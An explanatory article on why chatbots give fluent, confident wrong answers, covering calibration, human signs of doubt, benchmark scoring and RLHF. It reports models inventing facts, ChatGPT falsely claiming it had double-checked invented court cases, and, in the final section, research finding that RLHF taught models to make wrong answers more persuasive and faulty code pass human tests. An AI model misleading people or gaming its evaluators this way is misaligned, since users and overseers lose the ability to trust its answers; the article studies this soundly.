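# Fluent, confident wrong answers from AI and the loss of error cues

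## What is a fluent, confident wrong answer, and what is an error cue?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in ordinary prose. Some of their answers are false, and these usually read just like the true ones, with clean grammar, specific details and no hint of doubt. People who take advice from a doctor, a lawyer or a colleague rely partly on signs of hesitation to decide what to double-check, and these false answers lack such signs. Computer scientists and psychologists study why models write this way, how readers respond, and whether signs of doubt can be restored.

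In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT got both the title and the year wrong, answering that he completed "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002.

A former colleague of Kalai's with the same false memory might say, "Something about boosting and online algorithms, I think. Around 2002? It was definitely Carnegie Mellon. The library will have the exact title." She is wrong about the same things, but she gives her listener signs that she might be. She says "I think", describes the title only roughly, and gives the year as a question. She sounds certain only about the university, which happens to be right, and she says where to check the title. ChatGPT gave the false title, the false year and the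 true university with equal confidence.

Contradiction is another sign of error that a chatbot's reader misses. The other two chatbots gave different titles, years and universities. When Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A person who gave three birthdays in a row would lose the listener's trust, but someone who asks a chatbot once sees only one date and has no contradiction to notice.

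### The basic terms

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned from a huge body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that this writing is not labeled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate them. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer, and shapes much of the familiar chatbot style.

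An *error cue* is any feature of an answer or its delivery that is more common when the answer is wrong. A hedge, a pause or a contradiction can be one. But if a speaker hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the hedges are not error cues.

That also makes cues measurable. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) scores a phrase by the share of answers containing it that are correct. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, made a similar count for GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023, using multiple-choice questions with four options. Answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. So a hedge from those models was a real error cue, but an imprecise one, since nearly half of the answers that sounded certain were also wrong. Those models are old, but Yona,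 Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, still describe current models as poor at putting their uncertainty into words, though they cite evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, do it better.

Linguists use the term *epistemic marker* for a phrase that shows how sure the speaker is. Hedges ("I think", "perhaps") weaken a claim and boosters ("certainly", "undoubtedly") strengthen it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) lists some less obvious markers, including verbs such as "know", which take the truth of a claim for granted, and references to a source, such as "according to Wikipedia" or "I heard", which can signal either certainty or doubt.

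A *plain statement*, such as "It's Nouakchott" in answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania, has no marker. It doesn't claim certainty, but readers seem to treat it as if it did. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on boosted answers nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about as often, but they chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time. The group was small and nothing was at stake, but the result is a good reason to define a *confident wrong answer* as any incorrect answer that expresses no doubt, whether or not it claims certainty.

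*Abstention* means declining to answer, as in "I don't know". OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. It has no separate category for a hedged answer such as "I think it's Nouakchott, though I'd check", which counts as accurate or as an error depending only on whether Nouakchott is correct.

*Overreliance* means accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

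### Fluency, expressed confidence and accuracy

Fluency is how well an answer reads, and expressed confidence is how sure its wording sounds. Accuracy is whether the answer is true, which depends on facts outside the text. People easily confuse the three, partly because well-prepared human experts often give answers that are fluent, confident and accurate.

Fluency, confidence and accuracy can occur in any combination. Two sample answers from Zhou and colleagues are both fluent, but "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" is confident and false, while "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" is hesitant and true. A text message reading "vanuatu capital = port vila, def" is clumsy, confident and true.

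A model can also express different levels of confidence in the same answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. They had GPT-3.5 explain the same answer, that the carts then share a velocity, in wordings that sounded sure, somewhat sure and not sure. The answer is correct in every version, but some of the explanations contain errors. A short version that begins "I am sure" includes the false claim that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve momentum). A long unsure version suggests that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible once they have stuck together. The instruction concerned only the tone, but the model also supplied arguments to match it, some of them wrong. A single answer can therefore contain both true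 and false claims in equally fluent prose.

A model's internal confidence is separate from the confidence its wording expresses, and someone using an ordinary chatbot sees only the wording. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question. Yona and colleagues call the model's internal doubt "intrinsic uncertainty" and the doubt in its wording "linguistic uncertainty", and they want the wording to reflect the internal doubt.

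### Knowing the error rate and knowing the errors

Confidence can match accuracy in two senses. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, so eight in ten answers rated at 80% should be right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Both are calculated the same way whether the confidence comes from a model's words, its internal probabilities or a reader's judgement.

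Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three readers each estimate the probability that each answer is right.

| Answer | Truth | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |
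| 8 | right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | right | 60% | 40% | 99% |

Ann knows only the chatbot's track record, so she rates every answer at 60%. She is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the answers are right, but she can't tell which ones. Yona and colleagues use this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. Ben is also perfectly calibrated (four of the five answers he rates at 80% are right, as are two of the five he rates at 40%), but his ratings give some information about individual answers. Carla trusts the chatbot far too much, but she rates every right answer higher than every wrong one.

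The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Ann and Ben both score zero. Carla's ratings all fall in the top bin and average about 97%, but only 60% of her answers are correct, so her error is about 0.37.

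The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve". Steyvers and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. Ann's ratings tie in all of them, and a tie conventionally counts as half, so her AUC is 0.5, the same as pure guessing. Ben rates the right answer higher in 12 pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 2, so his AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Carla's AUC is 1 because she rates the right answer higher in every pair.

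The difference matters when the readers have to act. Ann can accept everything and take on four errors, reject everything and lose six good answers, or check all ten. Ben can check only the five answers he rates at 40%, which catches three of the four errors with half the checking but misses the one in answer 5. Carla would need to check only four, once she had learned where to set her cutoff. A notice on a chatbot's page that "AI may make mistakes" puts people in Ann's position at best, and in practice a somewhat worse one, because it gives no error rate.

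With a score as modest as Ben's, making errors rare also means losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71, the same as his. Withholding the least certain answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also removed 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

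Error cues move a reader from Ann's position towards Ben's. Hedging every answer equally doesn't help Ann, because even if the hedges match the overall error rate, she learns nothing more about answer 5.

### What counts as a hallucination

The usual name for these errors, "hallucination", has no settled meaning. Some writers would replace it with "confabulation" or "bullshit", and those who keep it disagree about what it covers. Kalai and Vempala quote the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm", which doesn't require the response to be confident. OpenAI uses three senses in one post. It first describes a model that confidently generates an untrue answer, then defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and later equates a model's hallucination rate with its error rate.

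An older usage of "hallucination", from research on automatic summaries and translation, concerns faithfulness to a source. The same text can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). The summary was a hallucination in the sense of an error about the world, but it may have been quite faithful to its source. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the original is unfaithful to its source but makes no error about the world.

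Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for using "hallucination" only for confident errors, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They don't use plausibility to separate hallucinations from other errors because current models are fluent by default and nearly every output looks plausible. An expression of uncertainty warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. Without that warning, they argue, a false statement gives the reader no reason to check it and so does more harm. Zhou and colleagues' participants chose to look up most hedged answers, which fits this reasoning.

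Few researchers have followed the narrow definition. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant unfaithfulness to a source and 4% meant inconsistency within a response. Even the 35% seems too high, because Kim and colleagues elsewhere say this group defined hallucination as a "confident or plausible" error, and they reject plausibility as a criterion. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and four said they had done so in their own work.

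Under the narrow definition, a model that began every answer with "I may be wrong" would never hallucinate, but all its readers would be in Ann's position. Yona and colleagues, who also define hallucination as confident error, try to prevent this by asking that each hedge reflect the model's internal confidence in that answer. The model can still be internally confident in a wrong answer. They call these errors hallucinations too, but regard them as honest mistakes that only more knowledge can remove.

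The definition also doesn't match the labels that Kim and colleagues use in their tests. They put each question to a model in many wordings. If none yields the right answer and at least one draws an expression of doubt, they label the question as expressed uncertainty, even if the reply to the original wording was confident and wrong. That may be sensible for diagnosing a model, but whoever asked the original question saw no doubt. For the reader's problem, answers have to be classified by the text on the screen, so here a hallucination is a confident wrong answer, or an invented detail, from a language model. Studies that call every error a hallucination also count hedged errors, so their rates on the same set of answers will be at least as high, and often higher.

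## How do human experts show doubt, and how reliable are the signs?

People answering a question aloud can show doubt before they give any answer, by taking a while to start. They often fill the gap with "uh" or "um". Stanford Magazine's *Explaining the, uh, Pauses in Speech* (1999) reports that, in work by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree, "uh" came before delays averaging 2.65 seconds and "um" before delays averaging 8.83 seconds. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) regard such sounds as signals. In their account, speakers comment on their own delivery as they talk, including its delays, rephrasings, mistakes and repairs.

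Self-correction is one sign of doubt. Someone who hears "in 2002, no, 2001" learns that the first date was wrong and that the speaker is checking herself, though the second date may be wrong too. A rising voice ("Around 2002?") and a hedge ("I think") cast doubt on an answer without replacing it.

Inconsistency between tellings is stronger evidence of error. If a witness gives two different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong. Consistency proves much less, because people can repeat the same mistake for years. To notice an inconsistency, the listener has to hear both versions or find a record of the first.

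Vagueness is a sign of doubt when a knowledgeable person would normally be specific, as when a colleague remembers only that a dissertation was "something about boosting". But a detailed answer isn't always well remembered. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) suggest that eyewitnesses who feel they ought to know may fill in details they don't clearly remember. Experts can also refer the question to someone else, as when a family doctor sends a patient to a cardiologist. The referral shows where her knowledge ends and where to find a better answer, unless she routinely refers every such patient.

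### Experiments with spoken answers

Smith and Clark (1993) studied several of these signs by asking people factual questions and comparing how they answered with how sure they felt. Unsure speakers took longer, used more fillers and hedges, and more often ended on a rising tone. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and then tested listeners, who used the signs to make reasonable estimates of how sure the speaker was.

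Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, ran a Dutch version on video. Twenty adults answered 40 questions, such as "Who wrote Faust?", while the experimenter sat behind a screen so that her face couldn't give them clues. The adults then went through the questions again and rated, from 0 to 1, how sure they were that they would recognize the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Psychologists call this rating the "feeling of knowing". Finally, they took the test.

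The average rating was 0.94 for correct answers, 0.70 for wrong answers and 0.43 when the speaker had given no answer. People who didn't know the ratings marked the signs of doubt in each recording. Among the answers, ratings were lower when a sign was present:

| Sign | Average rating with the sign | Average rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Filler | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| High final intonation | 0.84 | 0.91 |
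| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| "Funny face" | 0.68 | 0.91 |

Even after a delay, speakers were usually fairly sure. Several signs of doubt together were stronger evidence than one alone, and the number of signs in an answer correlated at −0.41 with the rating.

When speakers gave no answer, the pattern reversed. Those who paused before saying "I don't know" gave an average rating of 0.60, compared with 0.31 for those who replied at once. People who pause probably have the answer on the tip of their tongue, while those who reply quickly know they have nothing to search for.

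Krahmer and Swerts then showed clips of the adults' answers to 20 other adults, who rated how certain each speaker seemed. The ratings averaged 0.79 when speakers were sure and 0.32 when they were unsure. Doubt is probably harder to judge in ordinary conversation, because the clips showed only the extremes of each speaker's certainty. The speakers were students and university staff answering quiz questions with only a book token at stake, so they had less reason to hide doubt than an expert advising a client.

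### Why the signs are noisy

Those viewers judged how sure a speaker felt, but someone taking advice wants to know whether the answer is true, and confidence can be a poor guide to that. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the feeling of knowing as only moderately accurate at predicting whether people will recognize an answer they can't recall. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged 0.48 but varied widely between individuals, and they doubt that such results carry over to eyewitnesses.

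The voice carries some information about accuracy itself. In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions*, people picked a face they had seen before by saying "Number One", "Number Two" and so on. Their correct choices were louder, faster, higher pitched and quicker to start than their wrong ones. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, flashed a made-up word on a screen for 16 milliseconds and asked people to say which of two similar words they had seen. Their software could tell right answers from wrong ones by voice alone, even beyond what the speakers knew about their own accuracy, but its performance reached at most 60%, where chance is 50%.

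Delays are also hard to interpret without knowing the task. Goupil and Aucouturier cite earlier experiments in which observers could use response times to judge someone's confidence only if they had done the task themselves. A patient usually doesn't know how long a competent radiologist should look at a scan, so the patient can infer less from a pause than another radiologist could.

Some apparent signs of doubt have other causes. Jeong (2018), in *Intonation and Sentence Type Conventions*, distinguishes two kinds of English statement with a rising tone, one of which simply asserts something. An example in a 2017 draft of the paper is a waitress who knows her own name but politely introduces herself with "My name is Anna?" Goupil and Aucouturier note that wordings for certainty vary widely between languages, while the vocal signs seem more stable. Even the vocal signs may be less useful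 when people speak a foreign language. A student thesis, *The Sound of Learning*, found that the voice revealed less about learners' performance in their second language than in their first.

Speakers can also fake confidence, for instance to persuade or to seem dominant, but the signs aren't purely a performance. Goupil and Aucouturier's participants were alone when they spoke, and their confidence still affected their voices. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* found that the communicative setting made no difference to how often people stumbled or gestured.

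Doubt can also disappear before it reaches the person who needs it. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness might hesitantly pick a suspect from a police lineup and then hear from the officer that the choice was clearly right. By the trial the witness is sincerely confident, and the jury never sees the hesitation. Editing has a similar effect on written expert reports. The reader can't hear a pause or a change of tone, and sees only the final draft, from which a colleague may have removed some of the hedges. A polished human report therefore lacks many of the cues that are missing from a chatbot's answer, although its reader can often call the author and ask how sure she is.

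### When confidence works and when it backfires

Listeners tend to assume that a confident adviser is knowledgeable, which Price and Stone (2004) named the *confidence heuristic*. In their study, advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, and people judged the more confident advice to be better even when the advisers' past accuracy suggested otherwise. The assumption has some basis, since confidence and accuracy often go together in ordinary life, though sometimes only weakly. But more confidence doesn't always make an expert more credible. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence.

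Confidence can backfire when listeners discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, presented people with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one unsure. As The Psychologist recounts, people at first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though the unsure witness had not been confident about it. After that, they found the unsure witness more credible.

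MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. After that, they give more credit to a witness who is confident only when right.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this correction depends on feedback. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Better guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Each person had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Half of the advisers in each group were right about the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong by roughly 20 to 40 pounds each time. Participants saw the true weight after each of these guesses. Confidence helped the accurate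 advisers, but those who were confident but inaccurate got low credibility ratings.

In the second study, where feedback was either unavailable or costly, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about the performance of more confident advisers. Confidence therefore discouraged the checks that could have shown it was unjustified.

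Chatbot users are often in the same position. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday may never learn that the answer was wrong, and checking it takes time. Sah and colleagues studied advisers presented as human, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a chatbot. Still, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also chose to look up hedged answers and rely on those without hedges.

Even after observers learn that someone was overconfident, the penalty depends on how that person expressed the confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had people assess possible collaborators and advisers before and after learning how they had performed. Those who had put their unjustified confidence into words ended up with a worse reputation than cautious people, but those who had shown it through their manner still had a better one, because observers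 couldn't link them to a definite claim. The advantage disappeared when their manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

A chatbot's plain statement partly resembles both cases, because it makes a definite claim that the reader can check but gives no level of confidence. If the claim is wrong, some readers may feel misled, while others may decide that the chatbot never promised to be right.

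### Which ways of judging a source work on a chatbot?

People don't judge a source only by listening for doubt. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus considers five ways readers judge claims they find online: the authority of the source, its style, the plausibility of what it says, its record on things the reader already knows, and agreement with other sources. He argues that chatbots undermine nearly all of them.

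Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it learns patterns in what people write and has no separate contact with the world they write about. He concludes that it can't care whether a sentence is true, so everything it writes is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for truth. One objection is that researchers found an internal representation of the board in a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello moves. A chatbot is also trained on text about the game's history and Shakespeare's play, any of which could interfere with its choice of move.

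That reply gives a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could never be reliable enough to trust. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and the website doesn't care about truth either. His stronger point is that a chatbot's reliability is hard to know, because it varies with the topic and wording of the question, and the company may change the model between visits.

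Style is normally a useful sign of knowledge because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics along the way. Magnus borrows Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between "interactional" expertise (fluency in a field's language) and "contributory" expertise (the ability to do the work). The two tend to go together in people, but a language model learns the language directly from examples, so its prose can sound expert whether or not its claims are true.

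Readers can still reject claims that are obviously absurd. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had read the question could see that two of the names were wrong. Magnus thinks this "sniff test" is the only method that still works, and that it works only for rejecting claims. It will catch fewer errors as models improve, because the remaining mistakes will be more plausible.

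Magnus argues that a plausible claim is a weaker reason for belief when it comes from a chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't separate assertions from guesses. He says that how confident or timid it sounds is set independently of its claims. That is too strong, since the hedges Zhou and colleagues counted in 2023 models were real, if imprecise, signs of error.

Another common method is to test a source on a topic the reader knows and then trust it a little beyond that. Magnus calls this "calibration", though he doesn't mean a match between confidence and accuracy. It works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. When he started with a related and much-discussed argument, it could explain that argument quite well,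 but it then went on to write several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. The good answer would have encouraged a reader to believe the bad one, and the earlier questions had also led ChatGPT to invent an answer instead of saying it had no information. Magnus's example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023, so it shows that the method can mislead, but not how often newer models fail this way.

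Finally, a reader can consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one repeatedly, is little better than asking once. One of the lawyers who submitted invented cases had asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that it had double-checked. Yet repeating a question can expose an error, as it did when a chatbot gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

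Magnus also asks why anyone who plans to check traditional sources would use a chatbot. One reason is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A library catalog can quickly confirm a dissertation title, but it's harder to search when the reader has only a vague idea of the subject. This advantage shrinks when a long text contains many claims. Magnus points out that his own rough drafts show where he is reporting a fact and where he is speculating, so he knows what to check. A chatbot's draft doesn't show this, so he has to check every claim or take it on trust.

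## Why does a language model sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong?

Both stages of a chatbot's training help make it sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text, so it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. In the second, post-training, graders seldom reward answers that say "I think" or "I don't know".

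### Text prediction and rare facts

Pretraining adjusts the model to give more probability to the words that come next in its training text. The same patterns of grammar and tone recur in millions of documents, while a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The model can therefore learn what a sentence about that person's birthday should look like long before it learns the date.

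Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. In their test, half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

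Suppose the model accepts a third of the falsehoods. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they take up more than a third of the model's total probability, and the model will write one of them more than a third of the time. On the test, though, these mistakes affect only a sixth of the statements, because falsehoods make up only half of it. That explains the factor of 2 in the result:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ

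V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements actually occur. True statements that the model rejects also count towards the bound, because when δ and V/E are small, most of the probability those statements should have had must go to false ones.

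Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements as a group too much or too little probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training makes improvements of that kind. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, so a base model (one that has only been pretrained) makes these errors because it is calibrated.

The proof gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share is used because it indicates how many facts are missing from the text, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Einstein's birthday occurs many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark about concepts that don't exist, calls the same pattern well established: the rarer a concept is in the training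 text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it.

Errors have causes besides rarity. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable once developers go beyond pretraining. A program that could answer a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic and otherwise reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be very poor at imitating human writing, which is the aim of pretraining.

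### One answer from many possible ones

When someone asks for Einstein's birthday, a model may put nearly all its probability on 14 March, but for Adam Kalai's it may spread the probability over dozens of dates. In both cases the software picks one date and presents it in the same format, so the reader can't tell from the answer how many other dates were nearly as likely.

In a newer example, from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. It mentioned that the letters can stand for different things, but expressed no doubt about the meaning it gave. One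 real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

In the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, a language model's errors come from fitting it to the distribution of text, whatever order it writes in. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, so word-by-word writing does not by itself explain why a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" makes up a date.

The training text contains hedges, but they express the doubts of its writers. A model that imitates them will tend to hedge where people usually hedge, which may not be where the model lacks information. Developers also train models mostly on written text from the internet. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding podcasts and conversations so that models learn more ways to express doubt.

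### Why guessing pays

Post-training could correct some of this by rewarding a model for admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests companies use to compare models reward guessing instead.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

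Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. The average score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

and abstaining still scores 0. Answering is better when *p* − *L* + *Lp* > 0, which means *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

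Ben's ratings of the ten chatbot answers show how much the scoring rule can change the best strategy. Suppose a model had the same estimates, with four of its five confident answers and two of its five doubtful ones right. Without a penalty, it scores 6 points by giving all ten answers and 4 by withholding the doubtful five. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it scores 6 − 12 = −6 by giving all ten and 4 − 3 = 1 by giving only the confident five.

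Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. These tests affect models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and the versions they release.

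In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question included the number of points an abstention would earn, the same method improved every model's score.

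This is a convincing account of why a developer might prefer a model that guesses, but it doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from such tests. It also explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know" better than it explains why a model doesn't say "I think". A grader who checks only whether the answer is correct ignores hedges, so a model loses no points by adding one. The pressure against hedges has to come from graders who respond to wording.

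### What human graders prefer

Many developers use such graders in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The graders compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Anything that sways the graders, including tone, can end up in the chatbot's style.

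Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 for this effect, using 284 questions and 49 instructions, or about 125,000 queries. When the instructions didn't ask for reasoning or confidence, no more than 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker, a phrase that expresses certainty or doubt. When the instructions asked the models to express their certainty, about 65% of the answers contained one. Six of the nine models used boosters, which express certainty, significantly more often than hedges, which express doubt.

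They then compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. One GPT-3 model had only been pretrained, another had been fine-tuned on instructions, and a third had been trained with RLHF. The first two used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Among the Llama 2 models, the base versions also used more phrases expressing uncertainty, and the chat versions used more expressing certainty.

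Reward models may contribute to this uniform confidence by giving hedged replies lower scores, whether or not the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested one from the open-source project OpenAssistant with questions about the capitals of various countries. It scored only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those that emphasized certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Since the replies contained no answer, the reward model can't have scored the hedged openings lower for being wrong.

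The human choices behind that reward model showed a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters such as "certainly" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters didn't favor boosters, but they disliked hedges a little more. These counts can't rule out that some hedged texts may simply have been worse answers. Still, a reward model can turn a slight preference into a large difference in score, and participants in the same study relied on the plain statements it favored almost as much as on boosted ones.

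Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone also affects how many errors people notice. They gave five models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious way, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The study covered 1,500 outputs. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

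The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They also thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than outputs written without a special instruction, but the researchers counted fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate test of ten kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Instructing the model to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so training on such ratings would heavily penalize caution.

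### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The researchers used two reward models for the story task, one built for that task and one based on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

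RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their output more often. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
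| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF also made the models' errors harder to notice. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, so a reader could see that something was wrong. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. The faulty programs became harder to read, but they often passed every test the students wrote.

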